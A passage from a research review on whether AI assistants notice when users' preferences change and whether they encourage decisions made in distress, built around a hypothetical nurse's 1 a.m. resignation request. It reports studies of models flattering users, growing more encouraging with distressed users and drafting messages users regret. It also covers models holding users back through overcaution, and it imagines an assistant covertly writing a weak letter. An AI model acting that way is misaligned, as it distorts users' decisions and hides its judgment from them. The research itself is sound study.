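Despite these problems, a directive offers something that ordinary user history lacks. It is close to a resolution in Holton's sense, because the person made it expecting to want the opposite later. (Users can give an assistant a milder rule of this kind, such as a delay before it sends anything.)

### What a tribunal has and a chatbot lacks

A tribunal can question people and compare their accounts. Nixon wrote in his witness statement that he had not spoken to the owner on the day of the row. Under questioning he admitted they had spoken by phone that day and the next, and this was one of the main reasons the judge preferred the owner's account. Dana's assistant usually has only her version, and it cannot ask the manager what happened or watch Dana's face while she describes it.

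Courts can also hear from other witnesses, who may know things that a chat history doesn't contain. Six people gave evidence at Omar's first hearing, which Judge Stout thought was too short at one day. In C's case, the judge heard from her family as well as her doctors. Representatives of the Official Solicitor, who acts for people who may lack capacity, also met C and recorded what she said. An assistant could suggest that Dana call her sister, but it would have to rely on Dana's account of the call.

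Courts also publish reasons that people can challenge. Omar won a new hearing because he could point to what the first tribunal had overlooked. If an assistant privately concludes that Dana is not herself and writes a deliberately weak letter, or keeps changing the subject, she may never learn that it judged her and so have no chance to challenge the judgment.

These safeguards take time, and Dana wants her letter tonight. Judge Stout ruled more than three and a half years after Omar lost his temper. Tribunals can also consider what an employee did after resigning. At 1 a.m. the assistant is in a position more like that of Omar's line manager, who had to respond on the spot. The first two times, she told him to calm down and carried on as before, and he stayed. After the third, she decided that she could not work with him, which gave her a reason of her own to treat his resignation as final.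 Dana's assistant has no such reason, because it has not argued with her.

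## Do AI assistants notice when a user has changed?

Suppose Dana told her assistant in June that she likes working nights. In September she mentions that her nine-year-old niece has come to live with her and asks for packed-lunch ideas. In November she wants help choosing between two rotas. An assistant that recommends the one with more nights is relying on what she said in June and has missed that her life has changed. If she then writes in a rage at 1 a.m., it will compare her message with an outdated understanding of her.

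Tests of this ability have mostly used simulated users. They suggest that models often miss a change the user hasn't stated, and do much better when the user states it in one sentence.

### When only a life event points to the change

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated 360 users. A program gave each user a set of preferences, such as how they like to be encouraged, and language models wrote six months of conversations to match. Occasionally, a life event such as a new job changed two to five related preferences. The user mentioned the event in a short conversation but did not say what they now preferred. Some users showed the new preference in later conversations, and others never did.

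In each of the 4,245 test questions, the model must choose which of five replies best suits the user now. If a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference. A model that picks this reply may have recalled the old preference correctly but failed to update it.

The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8 percent of the time. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing, which was possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the history. On these questions, the reply that looks best without the history is usually wrong. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant goes wrong in ordinary use.

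All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly. The models were almost as bad at applying preferences that had stayed the same, so most of their errors had little to do with change.

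Li and colleagues then took 200 questions and gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27 and 58 percent, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. A paraphrase that never named the new preference helped almost as much, so the models were not just matching words. Even with the added sentence, GPT-6 Astra got about half the questions wrong, so noticing the change was only part of its difficulty.

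People can usually infer a user's new preference when given the relevant evidence. Three annotators read the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, then chose among five possible new preferences. The majority chose the intended one on 86.7 percent of 60 questions. On the 42 questions that all three answered correctly, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2 percent with the full history and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 percent, so current models differ a good deal even on clear cases.

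The benchmark's example shows how hard it is to define a change. A restaurant owner asks for comfort after a break-up in September and enjoys the assistant's gentle stories. In December she is nervous about a radio debate the next day and wants a boost of confidence. In the benchmark, the correct reply is now a three-step plan and a story counts as outdated, because the life events generated for her have changed her preference. But many people want stories after a break-up and a plan before a debate without any change in their preferences.

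### Why searching the history did not help

Many assistants search a user's history for passages that resemble the current question and show the model only those, not the whole history. Li and colleagues tested a keyword search, two searches by meaning, and a method that took the ten latest messages. All five models they tested did worse with each of these methods than with the full history. On questions about changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1 percent with the full history and between 40.3 and 42.8 percent with the four methods.

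Dana's rotas show why. Her question in November resembles what she said in June about working nights, but looks nothing like her request for packed-lunch ideas, even though the conversation containing that request also contains the news that matters. In the benchmark, keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1 percent. When models relied on the search methods, 37 to 47 percent of their wrong answers were the outdated reply, compared with about 30 percent when they had the full history.

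Better search would not be enough, since the two newer models struggled even when given every relevant conversation. Li and colleagues also told these models to write notes about the user, recording any preference that had changed, and then answer from the notes alone. To record a change, a model has to work it out while reading, and the models' scores dropped to 21.5 and 42 percent.

### How often do real preferences move?

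To decide how often life events should change their simulated users, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, each participant described a new experience they had planned, chose six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated each from 1 to 7. At the next survey, they said whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

Of 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5 percent changed several preferences, meaning that between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. The simulation uses 15 percent. The 17.5 percent figure rises to 69.6 percent if a move of one point is enough and falls to 6.6 percent if four points are required.

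Some ratings would have changed even without the events, just as people judging imaginary kidney patients reversed some of their choices between sessions. Participants also reported plans they had cancelled or postponed, and those cases could show how much ratings change when the planned event doesn't happen. The estimate leaves those cases out, so it can't show how much of the change the events caused.

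It also doesn't show which changes lasted, because it compares ratings only two weeks apart. Someone who comes back from a sailing trip loving early mornings may be sleeping in again by the next survey. But participants rated the same preferences again in later surveys, and Li and colleagues have released the data. Other researchers could use it to estimate how often a shift in a real person's preferences is an outlier and how often it is a change point. They should be careful about applying the answer to Dana, since most participants were single, nearly all were under 40, and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training.

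### Short bursts of interest

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from social media activity. It contains more than a million likes, saves, skips and other actions from 200 users, covering 30 days per user. A language model added chats, posts and calendars that match this activity. Some of the users' interests are lasting, such as a hobby. Others belong to a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation and may stop mattering when it is over.

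Jiang and colleagues identify interests largely by adding up points. Each deliberate sign of interest, such as a like, counts as one point, and each indirect sign, such as lingering on a video, counts as half a point. They classify an interest as short-term at 3 points, and as lasting at 20 points if the evidence is deliberate or 50 if it is indirect.

If Dana saves four posts about agency nursing in a week, that is enough for this method to classify it as a short-term interest. She may have been curious after a bad shift, or she may be starting a change that ends with her resignation. Four posts aren't enough to distinguish the two, because the method classifies every lasting interest as short-term at first.

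Jiang and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and memory on the benchmark's two relevant tasks. In one, a chatbot answers a question after a preference has changed or a short-term interest has expired. Scores ranged from 56.9 to 79.7 out of 100. Relying on an outdated preference counts as a failure, but a reply could also lose marks for other reasons, so the scores are only a rough measure of how often models did this. In the other task, models rank posts and must use a short-term interest while it is active, then drop it. Scores ranged from 44.9 to 60.3 out of 100.

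With written notes instead of the full history, GPT-5.5 got better at answering after a change (from 73.1 to 79.7) but worse at dropping expired interests (from 56.4 to 46.2). Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern. One possible reason is that a note such as "looking for hotels in Lisbon" doesn't include when the trip ends. Similarly, a note that Dana "wants to resign" could remain after her anger has passed.

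The histories are also composites. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the activity of about ten people with similar interests and creates new users by drawing from the pool, so a sudden new interest in one of these histories may come from a different person.

### The same person on different days

People also sound different from one occasion to the next without having changed their minds. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) collected 5,001 Reddit posts, three from each of 1,667 people, with each person's posts coming from three different communities. Software then rated every post on 26 psychological dimensions, including neuroticism, desire for achievement and willingness to take risks.

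About 74 percent of the variation was within individuals and 26 percent was between them, so two posts by the same person typically differed about 86 percent as much as two posts by strangers.

Some of that variation is measurement error, which the calculation counts as variation within the person. Harry and colleagues rated the posts by two methods, which barely agreed on any single dimension (the average correlation was 0.06) but agreed better on the overall shape of a post's profile. They point out that both methods gave nearly the same split, and that posts in communities about depression and suicide showed more neuroticism, as one would expect. The effect is probably real, but 74 percent is an unreliable estimate of its size.

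This means Dana's 1 a.m. message should sound different from her questions about wound dressings, whether or not she has changed her mind. An assistant that treated every such difference as a change in her would constantly revise its view of her.

Harry and colleagues also tested whether models adapt to a user's state. They gave three older models, including GPT-4o, 127 questions together with one of six descriptions of the user. One described a distressed user who needs reassurance, and another described a driven user focused on action. The models changed their replies when given a description, but it hardly mattered which one. Replies to the same question had an average similarity of 0.77 to 0.85, where 1 means the same meaning.

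That isn't always a fault. Of the 127 questions, 77 came from a set of questions about public opinion, and a distressed person and a confident one may deserve the same answer to those. A one-line description is also a much weaker signal than a page of furious typing, and today's models may behave differently. (Whether they go along with what a distressed user wants to do is a separate question.)

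Developers use reward models to score an assistant's replies during training. Harry and colleagues had three reward models score identical replies with different descriptions of the user. When the user was described as distressed, one model gave higher scores than it did with no description, and the other two gave lower scores. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore unintentionally affect how an assistant treats upset users.

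### Waiting before believing

A memory system can avoid some mistakes by not immediately treating everything a user says as fact. *PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each stored belief about the user a confidence between 0 and 1. A message that fits a belief raises its confidence. If a message is ambiguous, the system stores a hypothesis with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7, which becomes a fact if later messages raise its confidence to 0.8. Guesses about the user's mood or hidden goals fade if nothing supports them. If a message clearly contradicts a belief, the system immediately records the new claim at 0.85 and lowers its confidence in the old one.

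Zhong and colleagues tested this on simulated conversations in which the user's attitude gradually reverses. After the reversal, accuracy recovered to 84 percent. Without the hypothesis stage, it never got above 72 percent.

This design would suit the small hints that Dana drops in the spring, such as a question about agency pay, but it would do little on the night of the row. The system would be more likely to skip the hypothesis stage when her message is blunt. "I want to resign" flatly contradicts a stored belief that she likes her ward, so the system would probably record the claim as a fact straight away.

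CAPTURE, the system that Hossain and colleagues designed, is the most direct attempt at the problem. In their example, someone who has always wanted detailed technical answers suddenly seems to want short ones. The person may have become a manager, may want short answers only for morning meetings, or may be joking about a long reply. It is also possible that the sentence came from a document somebody else wrote. CAPTURE handles such a sentence in five steps:

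1. A small language model picks out the claim about the user. It notes how widely the claim applies, whether it sounds permanent, and where it came from.
2. Another component compares the claim with its running picture of the user. It then chooses to keep the old belief, add a new one, limit a belief to one setting, replace a belief, hold the claim, or ask the user.
3. The memory keeps beliefs in a stable, a contextual and a transient layer, which fade at different speeds. Apart from an adjustment that the system learns, a stable belief keeps 93 percent of its strength after a week, a contextual one 50 percent and a transient one 3 percent.
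4. A claim on hold can't influence any reply. If further evidence supports it, it moves into one of the layers, and otherwise the system drops it after 14 days.
5. If no action is clearly the best, the system asks the user. Hossain and colleagues set it to do so at most about once in twelve turns.

The system could store an impulse such as "wants to resign" in the transient layer, where it might be almost gone by the following Wednesday. But the system estimates how long a wish will last partly from the user's wording, and angry people say "never" and "for good", so it could mistake an impulse for a lasting wish. It can also replace a stable belief after three confident signals in one conversation, so Dana might trigger a replacement by asking three times before dawn. If she has quietly made up her mind and mentions it only once, the system could put the claim on hold and drop it after two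 weeks.

### What simple rules cannot do

Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how well some simpler rules can work. If a rule looks only at how recently the user confirmed the old belief and which channel the new claim came through, the share of false claims it accepts plus the share of genuine changes it rejects can't fall below a certain floor. The floor is higher when false and genuine claims are more alike in timing and channel. In one test set, it was about 66.5 percentage points. A rule that trusted only the user's own channel performed at that floor, accepting 20.8 percent of the false claims and rejecting 45.6 percent of the genuine changes.

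The proof concerns false claims made by someone other than the user, but its arithmetic also applies to impulses. Dana could type a furious request or a considered one into the same chat window, the same length of time after she last said something kind about the ward. A rule based only on the chat window and the elapsed time can't distinguish the two requests. Its rates of accepting impulses and rejecting considered requests must therefore add up to at least 100 percent, which is no better than always writing the letter or never writing it.

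CAPTURE uses the whole history, and it did better than the simpler methods in tests with 96 simulated users:

| Method | Genuine changes followed | Other remarks wrongly stored as changes |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the full history | 73.4% | 31.5% |
| Favour recent memories | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Let each new claim replace the old one | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Trust only the user's own channel | 74.1% | 19.6% |
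| Same training as CAPTURE, without the layers | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Favouring recent memories catches slightly more genuine changes but stores over four times as many false ones. The fifth row suggests that most of CAPTURE's advantage comes from training on labelled examples rather than from its layers. When Hossain and colleagues ran CAPTURE on HorizonBench, which contains no planted claims, it was no better at revising beliefs than the method that favours recent memories (0.78 against 0.79 on their measure).

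The remarks in the last column were sarcasm, typing errors and weak hints, and none was a sincere request that the user regretted the next day. CAPTURE's training examples don't teach it to recognise such a request. Its definition of a genuine change also includes passing goals, so it could correctly store Dana's impulse as something she wants tonight. The assistant would still have to decide whether to write the letter.

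Asking the user avoids the limit on simple rules because the answer adds new information. The proof assumes that this answer is equally reliable whatever led up to the question. In the simulations, the answers were right 92 percent of the time. The assumption fails if Dana is angry, because her anger would affect her reply to "do you mean it?" as much as her request.

Hossain and colleagues also had 40 people use an assistant for four to six sessions over two or three weeks. At the end of each session, participants labelled every preference the system had identified as genuine, temporary, limited to one setting, or wrong. The researchers then replayed the conversations through each memory system. A judge preferred CAPTURE's replies to those of a model with no memory in 67.5 percent of comparisons, against 63 percent for the method that replaces each old claim with the new one.

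Real people supplied the labels, which is an improvement on simulation. But they had to label a preference as temporary or lasting on the day they expressed it, before anyone could know which it was. Someone still excited about a new idea is likely to call it lasting, as projection bias would predict.

### Nobody has followed the real decisions

None of these studies follows real users through a major life decision to see whether they stand by it later. HorizonBench's simulated users change jobs, but its questions are about preferences such as the style of reply they like. A changed preference also lasts until another event alters it, so the benchmark has no users who demand something in anger and withdraw it the next morning.

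Real conversation logs rarely record when or why someone changed their mind, so even a benchmark based on real conversations has to invent the change. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. To test whether models can update what they know about a user, it adds a later conversation containing the new information, written by GPT-5.2 and checked by human annotators.

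A proper test of Dana's problem would need her original message, the assistant's judgement that night, and her own account weeks and months later. It would also have to allow for the effect of the assistant's reply, because someone who receives a finished letter at 1 a.m. may send it when she otherwise would not have.

A small study would also find few such requests. If one user in 500 asked for a letter like Dana's in a given month (an invented figure), a 13-week study of 160 people would find about one. Companies that run assistants could find far more in their logs, but the logs would seldom show what the person did next or whether they were glad of it.

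## Do AI assistants encourage decisions made in distress?

An assistant's answer may affect what Dana does next, whether or not the assistant notices that she has changed. In the most direct test so far, five of six commercial models were more encouraging about a risky plan when the user sounded desperate.

### The same plan, told calmly and in distress

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses three invented people who want to leave a steady job on thin evidence. The first is a 29-year-old office worker who wants to write full time after publishing essays online for a year, and who has about 500 followers, earns about $75 a month from writing, and has savings for six months. The second wants to borrow money to expand an online shop that has had one profitable month. The third spent a month abroad and wants to study and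 settle there, but has no plan for a job or visa.

People who pour out their feelings tend to write more. To separate the effects of emotion and length, the researchers wrote three versions of each case. The first gives all the facts in one message. The second spreads the same facts over several calm messages. The third adds burnout, loneliness and desperation to the second, so the writer says that writing is the only time they can breathe. In every version, the user then announces the decision, asks whether it is a good choice, and follows up by asking the model to just say it will be fine.

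Each model answered each version six times, which made 324 conversations. Another model scored the replies on eight items, each from 0 to 4. Four items measure encouragement, including praise and a supportive tone, and four measure caution, including warnings about money. If E and C are the two totals out of 16,

score = (E + 16 − C) / 32 × 100

A score of 50 means equal encouragement and caution. The average was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the calm conversation and 31.5 for the distressed one. The first difference could be due to chance, but the second almost certainly isn't, so emotion mattered more than length.

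| Model | Calm conversation | Distressed conversation | Change (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

Paying for a company's best model did not guarantee steadier advice. Only Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change. One of its replies included a question about whether the user really wanted to go abroad or only to get away.

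The average rise of 12.9 points equals about four of the scale's 32 raw points. A reply could gain that much by adding two raw points of encouragement and dropping two of caution. But a reply would also gain 12.5 points if it kept every warning and went from no supportive tone to a very supportive one, so some of the rise may be ordinary kindness.

The distressed user also tells the model something new. Someone who says they can't hold on much longer in their job has given a reason to leave it, even though their savings and follower count haven't changed. A sensible friend might take the wish to quit more seriously without becoming more confident in the plan to make a living from essays.

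Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored the replies, was also one of the six models under test. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same replies, the rise was 13.9 points. Two people who scored a sample of 72 replies largely agreed with Gemini's ranking but scored them about 24 points higher. If that gap held for all the replies, the distressed average would be about 55 instead of 31.5. The study's evidence that emotion makes models more encouraging is therefore stronger than its evidence that their replies remain cautious on balance.

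The users were also scripted, and they asked for reassurance whatever the model had just said, while a real person might have listened. They were exhausted and lonely, not furious, and had no history with the assistant. Each model had only 18 conversations in each version, so the exact effect sizes for single models are uncertain. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

### Leaning whichever way the user leans

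*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (Cahyono and Subramanian, 2025) tested five older models on 100 questions about breaking up, quitting a job, having children, moving and investing. The models answered on a scale from "yes" to "no", with "need more information" in the middle. The researchers then asked again under one of seven kinds of pressure.

Most models moved towards yes when the user wanted to go ahead and asked for agreement, and almost all moved towards no when the user did not want to go ahead, some in more than 70 percent of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini hardly moved. In one example, a model asked for more information before advising a burnt-out worker on whether to quit. The user replied that most experts give a different answer, without saying which, and the model switched to yes.

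Sycophancy can keep a person in a job as easily as it can push her to quit. If Dana asks an assistant for support on Wednesday night because she is furious, and again on Thursday because she is frightened about the rent, it might tell her to quit the first time and to stay the second.

The models also differed in how many questions they included in free-form answers. DeepSeek's model included six or more 61 percent of the time, while GPT-4o included none 42 percent of the time. Models generally included more questions when the right course was less obvious.

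### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that the 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. One of their three sets of material came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of 2,000 posts chosen because readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

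The 49 percent appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a side on only about 885 of 3,027 general questions about personal matters. An assistant is therefore quite likely to take no clear side on Dana's resignation, but if it does take one, it is more likely than a person to approve.

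In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a model set up either to affirm their behaviour or to criticise it. People who talked to the affirming model felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and were keener to use the model again.

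In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply, with similar results. Their judgment was the same whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had seen criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had seen approval.

No group received a neutral reply, so part of each difference may come from criticism making people more conciliatory. The researchers left such a group out because people often read neutral replies as agreement. An assistant that writes Dana's letter without comment may therefore seem to endorse it. But being less willing to make peace is not always a mistake. Dana, for example, has nothing to apologise for if her manager told her to falsify a chart.

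### Do people follow the advice?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, followed people for longer. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the first group said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5 percent of the control group, which suggests that many people will try a chatbot's suggestion on almost any topic.

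People followed advice nearly as often when more was at stake. They followed more than 60 percent of the suggestions that a model rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each one was. Among people with the most severe problems, 62 percent followed the advice.

But very few conversations included very high-stakes advice, and the researchers left the seven participants in that category out of their chart because the groups were too small. The study also relied on what participants said they had done, and a safety filter replaced any harmful reply before they saw it. The study is good evidence that people act on everyday suggestions, but much weaker evidence that they would resign because a chatbot told them to.

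Participants who talked to a version of GPT-4o that had their questionnaire answers and other personal details followed its advice slightly more often (77.7 against 73.6 percent). Luettgau and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers many conversations could have more influence. If so, the records that might help an assistant judge Dana's request would also make Dana more likely to follow its advice when it is wrong.

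Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed advice felt better than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. These results are averages, so one person could have been delighted to have left a job and another miserable about it.

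Regular use may affect people differently than a single conversation does. Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days. They became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, compared with people who carried on as usual. This daily use is closer to Dana's nine months of use than a single conversation is, but the experiment tested the habit of talking to an AI, not the quality of its advice on a decision.

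People who don't ask a chatbot may get worse advice elsewhere. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that leading models' single replies to questions about well-being were better than crowdsourced advice from people online, though it didn't directly assess whether the models' advice was safe. People also don't accept everything they read. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. That skepticism protects Dana only a little, because a chatbot can give plausible reasons for almost any decision.

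### Handing over the decision

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often people let an assistant decide for them in ordinary life, which experiments can't show. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for users who handed over judgments about right and wrong, or decisions or actions that depended on their own values.

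At the most severe level, users systematically handed over value judgments or actions. Each pattern appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases were more common. The researchers analysed 7,883 conversations with at least a moderate handover of value judgments and 13,172 with at least a moderate handover of actions. If these are all the cases in the sample, they make up about one conversation in 190 and one in 115, respectively.

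The problem was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of these patterns or of the model distorting the user's beliefs. In some, Claude called partners toxic or manipulative and told users to leave. In others, it wrote complete break-up messages, which users seem to have sent unchanged.

In 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 270 out of 1.5 million, the researchers also found signs that users had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, a reaction summed up by the phrase "it wasn't me".

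That is the closest these studies come to Dana sending her letter and wishing she hadn't. The true number is probably higher, because the method could count only people who came back to the same conversation and said they regretted it. The method also can't show what share of AI-drafted messages people regret, since someone who is glad to have ended a relationship has little reason to come back and say so. Immediate regret can also differ from a person's calm judgment, because someone may panic after sending a message and be relieved a month later that they sent it.

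About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. More vulnerable users were more likely to hand over judgments and actions to the assistant and to show signs of having acted against their values. This is a correlation, and someone in a crisis has more urgent decisions to make. Conversations with these patterns also got a thumbs-up more often than others, so a developer that trains on these ratings could make the problem worse.

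Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, describe the same tendency from the user's side. They distinguish prompts that ask a model to settle a personal question from prompts that ask for help in settling it. Their four pairs of roles would sort requests from Dana roughly as follows (the examples are invented):

| Task | The model settles it | The model helps Dana settle it |
|---|---|---|
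| Understanding someone | "Does my manager hate me?" | "What might explain the way she acted?" |
| Judging right and wrong | "Was I wrong to shout?" | "How might each of us see it?" |
| Choosing | "Should I resign?" | "What should I check before I resign?" |
| Acting | "Write my resignation letter" | "Make my letter shorter" |

In public collections of 68,000 prompts, requests of the first kind became more common between 2023 and 2026, and younger people made more of them. Another 52 people donated their own records, totaling 140,000 prompts. They tended to underestimate how often they used AI this way, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the results. Among a further 1,015 people, models that took a particular side led users to ask for more verdicts.

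This classification can't distinguish an impulse from a change of mind. Dana's request counts as handing over an action in either case. But if she decided in the spring and wants help because she hates writing letters, she has handed over only the wording.

The same paper mentions research on coin flips, which can help people notice what they already want. If the coin lands on "stay" and Dana is disappointed, her reaction suggests that she wants to leave. A sycophantic assistant is less useful for this because its answer already follows her mood.

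### What developers say their models should do

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that when a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and go through the pros and cons. In the same statement, OpenAI admits that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable and that it had withdrawn the update.

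OpenAI sets out its general rules in a public document, the *Model Spec*. The October 2025 version aims for models that are useful to people and do not cause them serious harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the document covers how models should respect users' freedom. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said that models should help users make their own best decisions, offering criticism where needed but not steering them. In December 2025, the company added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

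*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training Claude, accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. The Decoder quotes its instruction to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The document also rejects overly cautious advice that comes from fear of liability.

These rules fit a user who asks what to do better than they fit Dana. She has asked for a resignation letter, not whether she should resign, and a rule against answering that question doesn't settle whether to write the letter. Respect for her freedom is a reason to write it at once. The assistant might also have reason to ask a question first, out of concern for what she would endorse on reflection, but only if it suspects that she hasn't reflected, and her message may give it no way to know.

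Models also do not always follow their developers' rules. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 months after its statement about break-ups, but the model still became more encouraging when a user sounded desperate.

### Do models also talk people out of good decisions?

Most of this research tests whether assistants agree too much, so there is less evidence on whether they agree too little. The experiment by Shin and colleagues can't show this, because all three of its plans were weak and a model that warned against every plan would have done very well. Claude Opus 4.8 may have judged the plans correctly, or it may be just as discouraging to a writer with two years' savings and a signed contract.

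Some results from Cahyono and Subramanian do suggest too much caution. When users pressed the models for a clear decision or asked whether they were sure, the answers shifted towards "no" more often than towards "yes". Since many questions were about leaving a job, a partner or a country, "no" often meant staying.

Their safety measure raises a similar concern. A second model graded the free-form answers, rewarding open questions and penalizing any answer that presented a single course of action as the right one. Claude 3.5 Haiku got the lowest score, 90 percent, partly because it told people in clearly abusive relationships to leave. The researchers acknowledge that the score reflects a difference in approach more than a tendency to do harm, but they defend the standard because counsellors are supposed to let clients decide for themselves.

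Counsellors usually see a client again the following week, but a chatbot may have only one conversation with a frightened person who has finally asked whether to leave. Training a model to score well on this test could teach it to hold back when delay is most dangerous.

A model can also become more cautious without judging any better. Cahyono and Subramanian calculated the average difference between a small open model's internal activity on high-stakes questions and on low-stakes ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it answered made it more hesitant. When they asked the altered model whether to take a walk or do some stretching, it instead advised thinking carefully about the cost of a new laptop.

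A fairer test would include sound and weak plans, and present each one both calmly and in distress. Suppose 200 distressed people ask about leaving their jobs, and 50 of them have good reasons to leave. Model A encourages 10 percent of people whatever their reasons. Model B encourages 80 percent of those with good reasons and 30 percent of the rest. Model A wrongly encourages 15 people and Model B wrongly encourages 45, so Model A looks three times as safe in a test that uses only weak plans. But Model A also fails to support 45 of the 50 people with good reasons to leave, compared with 10 for Model B.

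## What should an assistant do when it cannot tell?

If the assistant sends Dana's letter and she was acting on an impulse, she may lose a job she wanted to keep, because her employer doesn't have to let her withdraw the letter. If she had made up her mind and the assistant holds her back, the harm depends on how long the delay lasts. A one-night delay does little harm, but if the assistant talks her out of the decision, she may spend years in a job she wanted to leave.

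Helping someone act on an impulse is a much easier error to notice than holding back someone who has really changed their mind. Someone who regrets sending a letter may come back to the same chat and say so. Someone who stayed in a bad job because a chatbot urged patience has no single event to regret, and probably never complains. A developer that learned only from complaints would therefore make its assistant too cautious.

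### Do people change too little?

Some of the best evidence on the second error comes from an experiment in the economist Steven Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2020). In 2013 he opened a website for people struggling with a decision. They chose a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and the site tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up. Levitt surveyed users two and six months later.

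People didn't have to follow the coin, but some did. On important questions, heads raised the share who made the change by about 11 percentage points. For quitting a job, the increase was 6 points after two months and 7 points after six months.

Because the coin was random, the heads and tails groups should have been equally happy if making the change had no effect. On important questions, their happiness did not clearly differ after two months. After six months, Levitt's figures imply that the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. Only about 11 in 100 people had acted differently because of the coin. If they account for the whole gap, the change made them about 2.2 points happier on average (0.24 divided by 0.11).

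The same calculation for quitting a job gives a gain of 5.2 points, with a range from about 0.7 to 9.7. A gain of 5.2 is hard to believe when participants averaged about 7 out of 10. The coin made so few people quit that a small chance difference between the groups produces a very large estimated effect per person. For breaking up, the estimate is 2.7 points, with a range from 0.2 to 5.2.

The participants were also unusual. Levitt recruited them mainly through media linked to his Freakonomics books and podcast. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to consider leaving a major decision to a coin. Many later stopped answering. Levitt received 13,935 surveys after two months and 8,159 after six, although 3,655 people never got the second survey because the experiment had ended.

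About 30 percent of participants had named a friend or relative who could report on them, so Levitt could check who had stopped answering surveys. Among participants whose friends considered them happier than average, 82 percent of those who had made a change answered the six-month survey, compared with 69 percent of those who hadn't. Among less happy participants, the gap was only about 5 points. A simple comparison of people who changed with people who didn't therefore makes change look better than it was.

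Comparing heads with tails avoids this problem unless happy people were especially likely to answer after getting heads. Levitt found no sign of that, but he had only about 100 to 150 people in each group at six months, too few to rule out a gap of ten points. His method also assumes that the coin toss affected happiness only through the decision. Someone who hoped for heads and got tails might have felt worse regardless of what they decided.

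These people were undecided, and nothing suggests that many of them were in a rage. Anyone who thought a change very likely or very unlikely even saw a message on the site saying that they seemed to have made up their mind already. The experiment is therefore less relevant to Dana at 1 a.m. than to a user who has gone back and forth for a year. If an assistant settles that user's question by appealing to their history, it may reinforce caution that is already excessive. Levitt himself advises choosing the change whenever you can't decide, according to Oxford University Press's *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020).

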